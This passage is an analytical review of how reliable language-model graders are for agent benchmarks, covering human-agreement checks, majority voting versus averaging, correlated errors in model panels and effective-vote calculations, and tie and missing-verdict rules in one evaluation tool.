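To check the grader, Treviño and colleagues sampled 95 of GPT-4o's own answers to the fully specified requests and compared its verdicts with human ones. They matched on 79 answers (83.2%). For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 89%. Treviño and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a credible substitute for human graders.

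FAIL-TaLMs doesn't separate the 16 disagreements into false passes and false fails, and the split matters a lot. Suppose the grader passed 65 of the 95 answers, in line with GPT-4o's overall pass rate of 68%.

| The 16 disagreements | True success rate | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false passes | 52% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Half of each | 68% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| All false fails | 85% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

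The same agreement figure can occur whether an agent succeeds half the time or rarely fails. In the last row, a grader that passed every answer would agree with the humans 85% of the time, more often than GPT-4o does.

The check also covers only one agent, GPT-4o, which was grading its own work, and that may introduce bias. Nobody compared the grader's verdicts with people's on answers from Claude, Qwen or Llama, or on requests with missing details or tools.

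Some of the benchmark's comparisons hold up despite these problems. If 17% of the verdicts on every agent are wrong, each pass rate could be off by up to 17 points in either direction. Two equally good agents could then score up to 34 points apart, but only if all the errors raised one agent's pass rate and lowered the other's. GPT-4o leads Llama 70B by 37 points and Llama 8B by 40, so even that extreme case wouldn't reverse their order. Its leads of 14 points over Qwen and 15 over Llama 405B hold up only if the grader grades these agents' answers about equally well, which is plausible but untested. Its one-point lead over Claude amounts to about six requests, which is too few to rank the two.

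Pass rates on the incomplete requests also rose sharply when agents could ask a person for missing details, from 31% to 61% for Claude, from 36% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 25% to 53% for Llama 405B. Each comparison uses the same agent with and without help, which removes one reason for the grader's error rates to differ. It is hard to doubt that help improved the agents' results, but the exact size of the improvement depends on how the grader treats guesses.

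Treviño and colleagues report confidence intervals, such as 63.1% to 70.8% for Claude's 67%, but these account only for chance in which requests were sampled and assume every verdict is correct. Their calculation that 92 requests are enough to detect "meaningful differences" has the same limitation. It also assumes a large effect, which between two agents would be a gap like 25% against 75%.

The 83.2% presumably describes the majority verdicts, since those determine the pass rate. If so, the 16 disagreements remained even after five votes. The paper gives no figure for a single vote, so readers can't tell how much the other four contributed.

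### When a majority beats one vote

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability p and the voters err independently. A majority of five is right if three, four or all five of them are right, and the probability of that is

**10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵**

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four voters are right. For p = 0.8, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. As more such voters join, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

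The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 30% of the time, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, and adding more voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards zero.

Repeated votes by one grader on one answer fit Condorcet's assumptions quite well, because the runs are independent and each has the same chance of being right. But that chance differs from answer to answer. A grader with 80% accuracy overall may be nearly always right about clear answers and usually wrong about misleading ones, such as the train answer with its unsupported claim about disruptions.

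A hypothetical grader that is right 92.5% of the time on 80 clear answers and 30% of the time on 20 misleading ones has an average accuracy of 80%.

| Votes per answer | Clear answers | Misleading answers | All 100 answers | If every answer had an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 21.6% | 83.0% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 16.3% | 83.0% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 9.9% | 82.0% | 98.0% |
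| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The first few votes raise accuracy by removing occasional errors on the clear answers. After that, few of these errors remain, while the majority verdict on the misleading answers becomes more reliably wrong. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls back to 80%. More votes bring the verdict closer to the one the grader gives most often, so they help only on answers it usually grades correctly.

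Statisticians measure this effect with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in right and wrong votes that comes from differences between answers. ρ is 0 if every answer is equally hard for the grader, which is Condorcet's case, and 1 if the grader always votes the same way on a given answer. For the invented grader, ρ is 0.39.

Measured values of ρ tend to be higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) had graders choose the better of two answers and sampled each grader several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs built to mislead graders, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for graders from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for graders made by MiniMax.

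Yang and colleagues also adapted Condorcet's calculation by letting the grader's chance of being right vary between answers. The chance follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, whose spread is set by ρ. Under this formula, if a grader is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.7, five votes raise its accuracy only to 80.7%. The formula's predictions were off by a median of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on a second dataset, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for predictions that assumed independence. The adapted formula had an advantage because they estimated ρ from the same votes, but the improvement is large enough to leave little doubt that independence was the faulty assumption.

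Their weakest grader shows why an average accuracy can't be put straight into Condorcet's formula. It was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, so the formula predicts a fall to about 43% with five. Instead, its accuracy rose to 48.2%, a gain of roughly eight pairs.

### Repeated votes on agents' work

Choosing between two answers is a different task from passing or failing one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to pass-or-fail grading. Its benchmark has 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports or the full traces of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Two groups of people labelled every item separately, agreed on 90.4% and settled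 the rest by rechecking the evidence.

To test voting, Peng and colleagues ran each of six graders nine times on a fifth of the items. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy on the coding traces, compared with a single vote.

| Grader | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
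| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Three to five votes give most of the benefit, and on the research reports no grader gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. The coding sample has only about 170 items in four equally weighted categories, so one changed verdict in a small category can move the score by more than a point, and the small differences in the table could be noise.

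GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rises slightly and then falls as votes are added, much like the invented grader's. Peng and colleagues sorted the items by how often the model's nine runs were right. On 19.8% of the items, it was wrong more often than right. On those items, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of five 4.4%. The figure for nine votes is 0% by construction, because they used the same nine runs to group the items.

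The 10.5% figure suggests that the grader was consistently wrong on these items, rather than switching between right and wrong answers. If it had a 10.5% chance of being right on each item, five independent votes would all be wrong 57% of the time. A team that sent only split votes to human reviewers would miss more than half of these errors.

Wrong verdicts of this kind often have a cause that persists from run to run, in which case asking again is unlikely to change them. Peng and colleagues read the mistakes of leading models and found two main patterns: graders accepted partial evidence as full compliance, or they added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In one case, a coding agent had to read a file before editing it. The agent edited a file it had just created, without reading it first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave it a pass, apparently on the grounds that the agent already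 knew the contents.

On the coding traces, an instruction to pass only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, well above any gain from voting. But the same instruction lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points, so a stricter prompt needs testing on the grader that will use it. Putting five requirements into one prompt also lowered Kimi K2.6 by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 by 35.4. A team that can afford five calls would do better to check five requirements separately than to ask about all of them together five times.

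Very large numbers of votes don't make a grader reliable either. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), graders judged solutions to mathematics problems up to 64 times each. The experiment set the vote threshold, which didn't have to be a simple majority, to catch as many flawed solutions as possible while rejecting no more than 5% of the sound ones. For one grader, going from 16 to 64 votes lowered the share of flawed solutions it caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on another.

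### Three runs against one, and switching the randomness off

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured the gain from voting on a simpler pass-or-fail task, in which graders decided whether a machine-written summary was factually consistent with a news article. The test combines six datasets, with about 5,200 human-labeled summaries in total. Each of three open models graded every summary three times with the same prompt and settings, then once with sampling switched off. With sampling, a model chooses at random among likely next words, so its replies vary. Without it, the model always picks the most likely word.

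The last column below, added for comparison, gives the calculated result of three independent votes if the grader were equally accurate on every summary.

| Grader | One run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling off | Three independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 89.0% |

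All figures are balanced accuracies. Voting raised every grader's score by 1.2 to 2.5 points. If the votes had been independent, voting would have added 4.4 points for Llama and more than 8 for each of the other two.

The graders differed widely in consistency. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.33 across Llama's three runs, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen3. Qwen3 was also the most accurate, and it gained the least from voting because it had fewer random errors to correct. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or telling the graders to think step by step, made almost no difference to their consistency.

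Switching sampling off lowered performance by 0.7 points for Llama, 0.5 for the DeepSeek model and 0.2 for Qwen3, compared with an average sampled run. That is thin evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that doing so hurts performance, because the sampled runs varied by about as much or more (standard deviations of 2.1, 0.5 and 0.3 points). A grader without sampling performed about as well as one ordinary run, but it misses the extra point or two from voting because it produces only one verdict.

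Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that sampled grading matched human preferences better than deterministic grading. So there is no sign that removing the randomness makes a grader more accurate, though it does make the grader's verdicts, including wrong ones, easier to reproduce.

### Eleven trials for a stable verdict

A common recommendation is to take about ten votes. One source for it is *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), in which two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions. Yagubyan had each model make every comparison 50 times, far more than most researchers do, and choose the first answer, the second or a tie each time.

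On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 trials to estimate how often a smaller vote would reproduce the 50-trial result.

| | Matches with one trial | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 86.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions | at least 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable questions | below 90% | 15 | more than 50 |

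The average combines two very different groups of questions. The median question had a flip rate of only 4% to 6%, but each model had eight questions on which more than a fifth of its verdicts went against its usual choice. Eleven votes are more than the stable questions need, but not enough for the unstable ones.

These figures measure the grader's stability, not its accuracy. They compare the grader's verdicts with its own majority over 50 trials, and no human judged the same pairs. A grader that passed every answer would always match its own majority, even with a single vote. Yagubyan nevertheless translates the flip rate into about 14 "incorrect" outcomes on a 100-question benchmark, falling to about 5 with 11 trials. Those outcomes differ from the grader's usual verdict, but some of them may be correct.

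The task also differs from pass-rate grading in ways that probably make its verdicts less stable. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality and shuffled which came first from trial to trial. Some of the flips therefore reflect a preference for the first or second position, which can't arise when a grader reads only one answer. The results for agents' work suggest that three to five votes provide most of the benefit of repeated voting on pass-or-fail questions.

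Switching sampling off reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. GPT-4o mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%, with one question still at 50%. Yagubyan suspects the remaining flips come from small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. A single run with sampling off therefore doesn't guarantee a reproducible verdict from a commercial model.

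Random slips in grading partly cancel out over many tasks, so they affect the pass rate less than they affect single verdicts. If each of 575 verdicts had a 13.6% chance of going against the grader's usual verdict, regrading the same answers would typically move the pass rate by 1.4 points. Taking the majority of five votes would cut that to 0.6 points. Both shifts are small compared with the 17% of verdicts on which GPT-4o and the human reviewers in FAIL-TaLMs disagreed.

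The benchmark therefore seems to have put too much of its budget into repeated votes and too little into human labels. Grading six agents five times on each request, plus a further run without tools, takes up to about 70,000 calls to GPT-4o, while the human check covered 95 answers. Three votes would probably have been almost as accurate as five. Human labels for a few hundred answers, spread over all six agents, would have shown whether the grader tends to be too lenient or too strict, and whether its errors differ between agents.

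### Averaging the votes instead of counting a majority

The five votes on an answer can also be averaged. Three passes and two fails then score 0.6, instead of the 1 that a majority vote gives. StableToolBench averages its three gradings of each answer.

Extra votes make the average steadier without changing its expected value. A majority vote rounds each answer's result to pass or fail, which does change the expected score. Suppose the grader passes each of one agent's answers 60% of the time and each of another's 40% of the time. Averaging the votes gives expected scores 20 points apart, while a majority of five gives 68.3% and 31.7%, a gap of about 37 points. The majority widens the gap whether it reflects a real difference in quality or the grader's bias toward one agent's style.

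The experiments that favour averaging used graded scores, where averaging also helps by breaking ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the grader assigned to it. This mean picked the better of two answers more accurately than the single most likely score did in 92 of 120 cases. With GPT-4o scoring answers from 1 to 9 on one benchmark, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Rounding the mean to a whole number reduced accuracy to 85.2%, so most of the gain came from the decimals, which separate answers that would otherwise tie. A majority vote on pass or fail is an average rounded to 0 or 1, so it loses the detail in those decimals.

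Ties also explain much of the gain that Lail and Markham (2026) report in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question from 1 to 10 and checked whether the best answer got the highest score. Averaging eight scores per answer instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and three scores were enough for most of that gain. They counted every tie as an error, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions. The share of questions where GPT-5.4 scored a wrong answer highest rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. If ties had been settled by a coin toss that was right half the time, accuracy would have been about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. The seven extra scores therefore probably improved accuracy by closer to 2 points than 10.

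Neither experiment compared averaging with majority voting on pass-or-fail verdicts, so it remains unclear which comes closer to human judgment on them. Averaging makes a pass rate easier to correct, because the TPR and TNR of single verdicts also apply to an average of any number of them and need to be measured against human labels only once. A majority vote has its own TPR and TNR, which change with the number of votes, so a team that moves from three votes to five has to measure them again.

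## Panels of different models: how many independent votes they contain

If GPT-4o passes the train answer because it overlooks the timeout in the tool outputs, asking it again probably won't help, but a model from another company might notice the timeout. That is why some graders are panels, in which different models vote on the same answer. A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Several studies have measured how much the mistakes overlap, and on some tasks nine models amount to roughly two independent votes.

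### Three small models in place of GPT-4

In 2024 the usual grader was GPT-4, which was slow and expensive. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using three smaller models from different companies instead: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. The panel decided right-or-wrong verdicts by majority vote. It averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three graders often failed to produce a clear majority on that scale.

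They tested the panel on six datasets. Most contained factual questions, some of which took several searches to answer. The last was Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. For the factual questions, the graders had a reference answer, and human reviewers decided whether each model's answer contained it. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the reviewers on three of the datasets.

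| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three and was seven to eight times cheaper. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

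But most of that advantage didn't come from voting. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on every dataset, and it cost less than the panel. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on the first two datasets and 0.006 lower on the third. A better prompt could also mostly fix a problem with GPT-4, which Verga and colleagues suspected was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of comparing them with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

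The better argument for the panel is that it graded different models more evenly. Uneven grading can reverse a ranking. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each grader gave each model with the accuracy human reviewers gave it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least even grader. On Chatbot Arena Hard, the panel's ranking was also closer to the human voters' ranking than any single grader's was (a rank correlation of 0.778, against 0.730 for GPT-3.5 and 0.667 for GPT-4).

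### Counting the independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel on a task with unusually rich human labels. The nine models came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The task was natural language inference, in which a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, some people would say that "Two women are waiting at a bus stop in the rain" implies that the women are getting wet, while others would point out that the stop may have a roof. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the grader instead picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item,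 and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

The number of independent votes in a panel, or its effective votes, is

**n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. To calculate φ, Kohli marked each verdict 1 if it differed from the human majority and 0 if it matched, worked out the correlation between these marks for each of the 36 pairs of models, and took the average. φ is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items.

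On MNLI, the correlation between models' errors (φ) was 0.391. Two models that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were unrelated, but on about 19% at this correlation.

For the full panel of nine models, n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. For a panel of five with the same φ, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391) = 5 / 2.564 = 1.95. Going from five models to nine therefore adds less than a quarter of an independent vote. Adding more models with the same φ can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

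Some overlap is expected, because hard items cause errors in every model. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within each group. The average correlation dropped to 0.06, so items that people find hard explain only a small part of the overlap. Other items may be hard for language models in ways that people don't notice, but adding more models to the panel wouldn't help with those either.

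Effective votes describe how steady the panel's average vote is, and don't translate directly into accuracy. The adapted version of Condorcet's calculation that Yang and colleagues used for repeated votes gives a rough estimate of accuracy. If every model is right 80% of the time and φ is 0.391, a majority vote of three models is right 82.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 83.5% of the time. With independent errors, those figures would be 89.6% and 94.2%.

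The same formula works for repeated votes from one grader, with the intraclass correlation ρ in place of φ. At the values Yang and colleagues found, about 0.7 and 0.95, five repeated votes are equivalent to 1.3 and 1.04 independent votes. A panel of five different models does better, at 1.95, but the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. For the same number of calls, different models probably give more independent information than repeats do, but still far less than fully independent votes would.

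### Nine models against the best one

Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with the panel's most accurate model and with a simulation in which each model kept its own error rate but the models erred independently. In RewardBench, the fourth dataset, the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Panel if errors were independent |
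|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine graders matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three datasets, by 6.5 points on SNLI. Using all nine therefore cost more than using the best one alone and gave no better results.

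But a team can't pick the best model without human labels, as Kohli acknowledges, and the best model changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random. A panel is a reasonable choice for a team that has no labels, but a team with a few hundred could test each model and might do better with just one.

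Kohli contrasts this result with that of Verga and colleagues, describing theirs as a comparison with the average grader. But their table lists every member and shows much the same pattern, with the panel roughly matching its best member.

Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than split ones, but less reliable than they appear. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the models' errors had been independent, practically all of them would have been right. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. People reviewing every item without a unanimous verdict would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have to review 681 items.

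Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly, from an average of 0.44 between two models from the same company to 0.39 between two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. A panel of seven with only the best model from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. It seems that the strongest models tend to fail on the same hard items.

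Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason before answering gave slightly worse results, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

### Weighting the votes

Kohli also tried three more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. The first gives more weight to models that are right more often. The second, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each model's error pattern from the votes, without human labels. The third gives less weight to models whose errors resemble the others'.

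| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

None of these methods helped consistently. Dawid–Skene estimates the truth from the votes alone, so a mistake that most models share can look correct. Weighting by correlation did best on three datasets but lost 2.5 points on the fourth, AlphaNLI.

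Kohli blames the shared errors and concludes that no way of combining the votes can get around them. This seems too strong. Weighting by accuracy changes little when the models are about equally accurate, as they were on MNLI (64% to 72%), because the weights are then nearly equal. Putting all the weight on the best model is also a way of combining votes, and on SNLI it closes 46% of the gap between the simple majority and the independent prediction. The best model was chosen on the same items, so the true figure is probably a bit lower. Still, the experiment mainly shows that these particular methods fail, and that labels are more useful for choosing graders than for fine-tuning the weights.

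### Thirty-two models, and which to leave out

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeats the count with 32 newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models had on each dataset.

The larger pool has more than three times as many models as the panel of nine but gives fewer effective votes, which is possible only if its models' errors are more alike. Solving the formula for the average correlation gives 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48 on the three datasets, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the nine. Newer models may resemble each other more, but the pool also contains several closely related versions from most companies, such as four Kimi models, and that alone could raise the average.

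Li and colleagues also calculated larger effective panel sizes, up to 6.5, by using the full spread of human opinion instead of a single correct label. Those figures are useful for predicting how divided people would be about an item. For a pass rate, where each verdict is either right or wrong, the relevant figure is about two.

A strong model adds little to a panel if several other members already make the same mistakes, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and seven models, about 200,000 and 3.4 million per dataset. In every case, they found panels that were both more accurate and more diverse than the one made up of the most accurate models, and replacing one or two of its members was enough. On SNLI, the seven most accurate models reached 85.9% as a panel, and the best swap of up to two raised this to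 88.6%. When they chose the swap for diversity and required only that accuracy not fall, the models removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

These panels were chosen and tested on the same 1,000 items, which inflates the gains. The swaps chosen for diversity raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, or 1 to 11 items, and the best of several thousand candidate panels could easily gain that much by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the panel of seven on SNLI, where 118 of the 175 possible single swaps improved both accuracy and diversity, than for the panel of five on MNLI, where only 13 of 135 did. The advice to drop redundant models is probably sound, but a team should confirm any particular swap on newly labeled items.

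### Do these results apply to agents' answers?

Sentence puzzles with disputed answers are very different from agents' work. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people gave the panel's answer. Some of these "errors" are minority opinions, and models that share a minority opinion will look as if they share a mistake. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items.

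Disputed labels can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 179 clear items, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed in advance, they had 1.99. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found a similar overlap when models rated the quality of chatbot answers, with about 1.5 effective votes in panels of three.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (autumn 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared the errors of ordinary language-model graders with those of Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They expected such a different design to produce different mistakes. They used material closer to real grading than sentence puzzles are, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies to health questions.

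Three language models graded the 84 items that Jev had got wrong with the most confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The estimated rate by chance was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often (94.8%). For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the models repeated 86.5% of the errors, compared with 47.9% expected by chance.

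These 84 errors all came from datasets that mostly use rating scales, where models can share a mistake just by being a little stricter than people. Human raters had also disagreed on most of the items. The health questions are closer to pass-rate grading, since each criterion is either met or not. On those questions, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 24.8% by chance, which is a smaller but still clear overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the graders' verdicts into juries, and no jury was reliably more accurate than the best single grader.

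*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests a panel directly on agents' work and finds that the panel helps. The benchmark gives agents real design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Kubernetes and asks them to find flaws and suggest fixes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash check each response against a list of points that the project's own experts had raised. Each model judges every point three times, and a point counts as satisfied if at least five of the nine verdicts are positive. Two people independently labelled 852 of these points.

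| Agreement with | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Majority of nine verdicts | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| The other reviewer | 89.6% | 89.6% |

A single verdict matched a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average, about as often as the two reviewers matched each other. The majority vote of nine verdicts agreed with each reviewer more often, but only on about ten more of the 852 points. The nine verdicts include both repeated votes from the same model and votes from different models, and either could have produced the gain.

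This result is compatible with Kohli's because it compares the panel with an average verdict rather than with the best of the three models. Kohli's panel also beat its average member on MNLI, and the improvement was modest on both tasks.

The remaining errors in *SLR-Eval* are more worrying than the small gain. On the 763 points where the two reviewers agreed, the panel made 32 errors, all false fails. The published percentages imply that both reviewers had marked about 211 of those points as satisfied, so the panel's TPR was about 0.85 and its TNR 1.00. Overall, the panel passed 22.4% of the points, while the reviewers passed 27.7% and 32.3%. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it rules out credit for partial coverage for all three models. Even when a panel's models differ, they usually share one prompt and see the same evidence, so a fault in either affects every vote.

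None of these studies reports φ for pass-or-fail verdicts on agents' answers, but a team can calculate it from its own human labels and each grader's votes. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilised after 200 to 300 items. The models there were wrong about a third of the time, so a panel that rarely errs would need more labels. Kohli suggests treating a panel with caution if its effective votes are less than half its size, but the result depends heavily on panel size. At the same φ of 0.391, a panel of three passes (1.68 out of 3) and a panel of nine fails (2.18 out of 9). It makes more sense to look at φ directly and to check whether the panel beats its best member on the labelled answers.

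### Ties and missing verdicts

Panels also need rules for ties and for graders that return nothing usable. In two tasks with two labels each, Li and colleagues found that four of the most accurate models tied on 2.1% and 7.0% of items. With five models, there were no ties.

But a panel with an odd number of graders becomes even when one fails to return a usable vote. Acharya and colleagues counted how often 13 open models returned output that a program couldn't read. The average failure rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another that included prompts in many languages. On the second dataset, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, failed a third of the time.

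Researchers handle unreadable verdicts in different ways. Kohli replaced them with random labels, which was harmless because fewer than 0.1% of verdicts were affected. Acharya and colleagues recorded them as zero on every scale. If two graders give an answer 4 out of 4 and the third grader's reply is unreadable, the average falls to 2.7, which makes the answer look mediocre. They recommend replacing the average with a form of median, which stays at 4 in this example. A majority vote on pass or fail already has some of this protection, because one unreadable verdict can't change the result when the other two graders agree.

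According to the documentation page *Grader*, Microsoft's evaluation tool Vally sends an agent's trace to several models at once and, by default, averages their scores on a five-point scale, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. The answer passes if the average is at least 0.5. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 therefore pass with an average of 0.6, even though two of the three graders scored the answer below 0.5. Users can choose a majority vote instead, in which case Vally uses the average to break ties.

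If a grader fails to return a verdict, Vally leaves it out and combines the remaining scores. The panel fails the answer for lack of verdicts only if every grader is missing. This keeps an evaluation running through an outage, but it can also make the grading more lenient. Suppose three graders give pass-or-fail verdicts under the majority setting and one drops out. If the other two disagree, the average is exactly 0.5, which meets the default threshold, so the answer passes with one vote instead of the two it would have needed from all three graders.

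The effect can be large on doubtful answers. If each grader independently has a 30% chance of passing an answer, the outcome depends on what happens to the missing verdict:

| Situation | Chance that the answer passes |
|---|---|
| All three graders respond | 22% |
| One is missing and a tie counts as a pass | 51% |
| One is missing and counts as a fail | 9% |

Real graders' votes are not fully independent, so the differences are smaller but in the same direction. A threshold slightly above 0.5 would make ties fail instead of pass. Microsoft's tool lists any failed graders with each result, so a team can find the affected answers and grade them again with the full panel.

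## Feedback on student programs: graders that pass wrong answers

A panel can't catch a wrong answer that nearly all of its members pass. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues found that this happens often when language models grade comments on students' code. The 14 models they tested passed nearly all of the good comments, but most of the models also passed more than three-quarters of the bad ones.

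### Fourteen models as writers and graders

Each of the 14 models corrected 366 faulty Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments, and wrote comments on the lines it had changed. All 14 then graded every comment, including their own, as valid (a pass) or invalid (a fail). A comment is invalid if it gives wrong advice or refers to code that isn't in the program. In one sample task, a student tries to swap two variables with `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing, so a comment telling the student to write `x, y = y, x` is valid.

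The graders received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program and the test results, and they had to write an analysis before each verdict.

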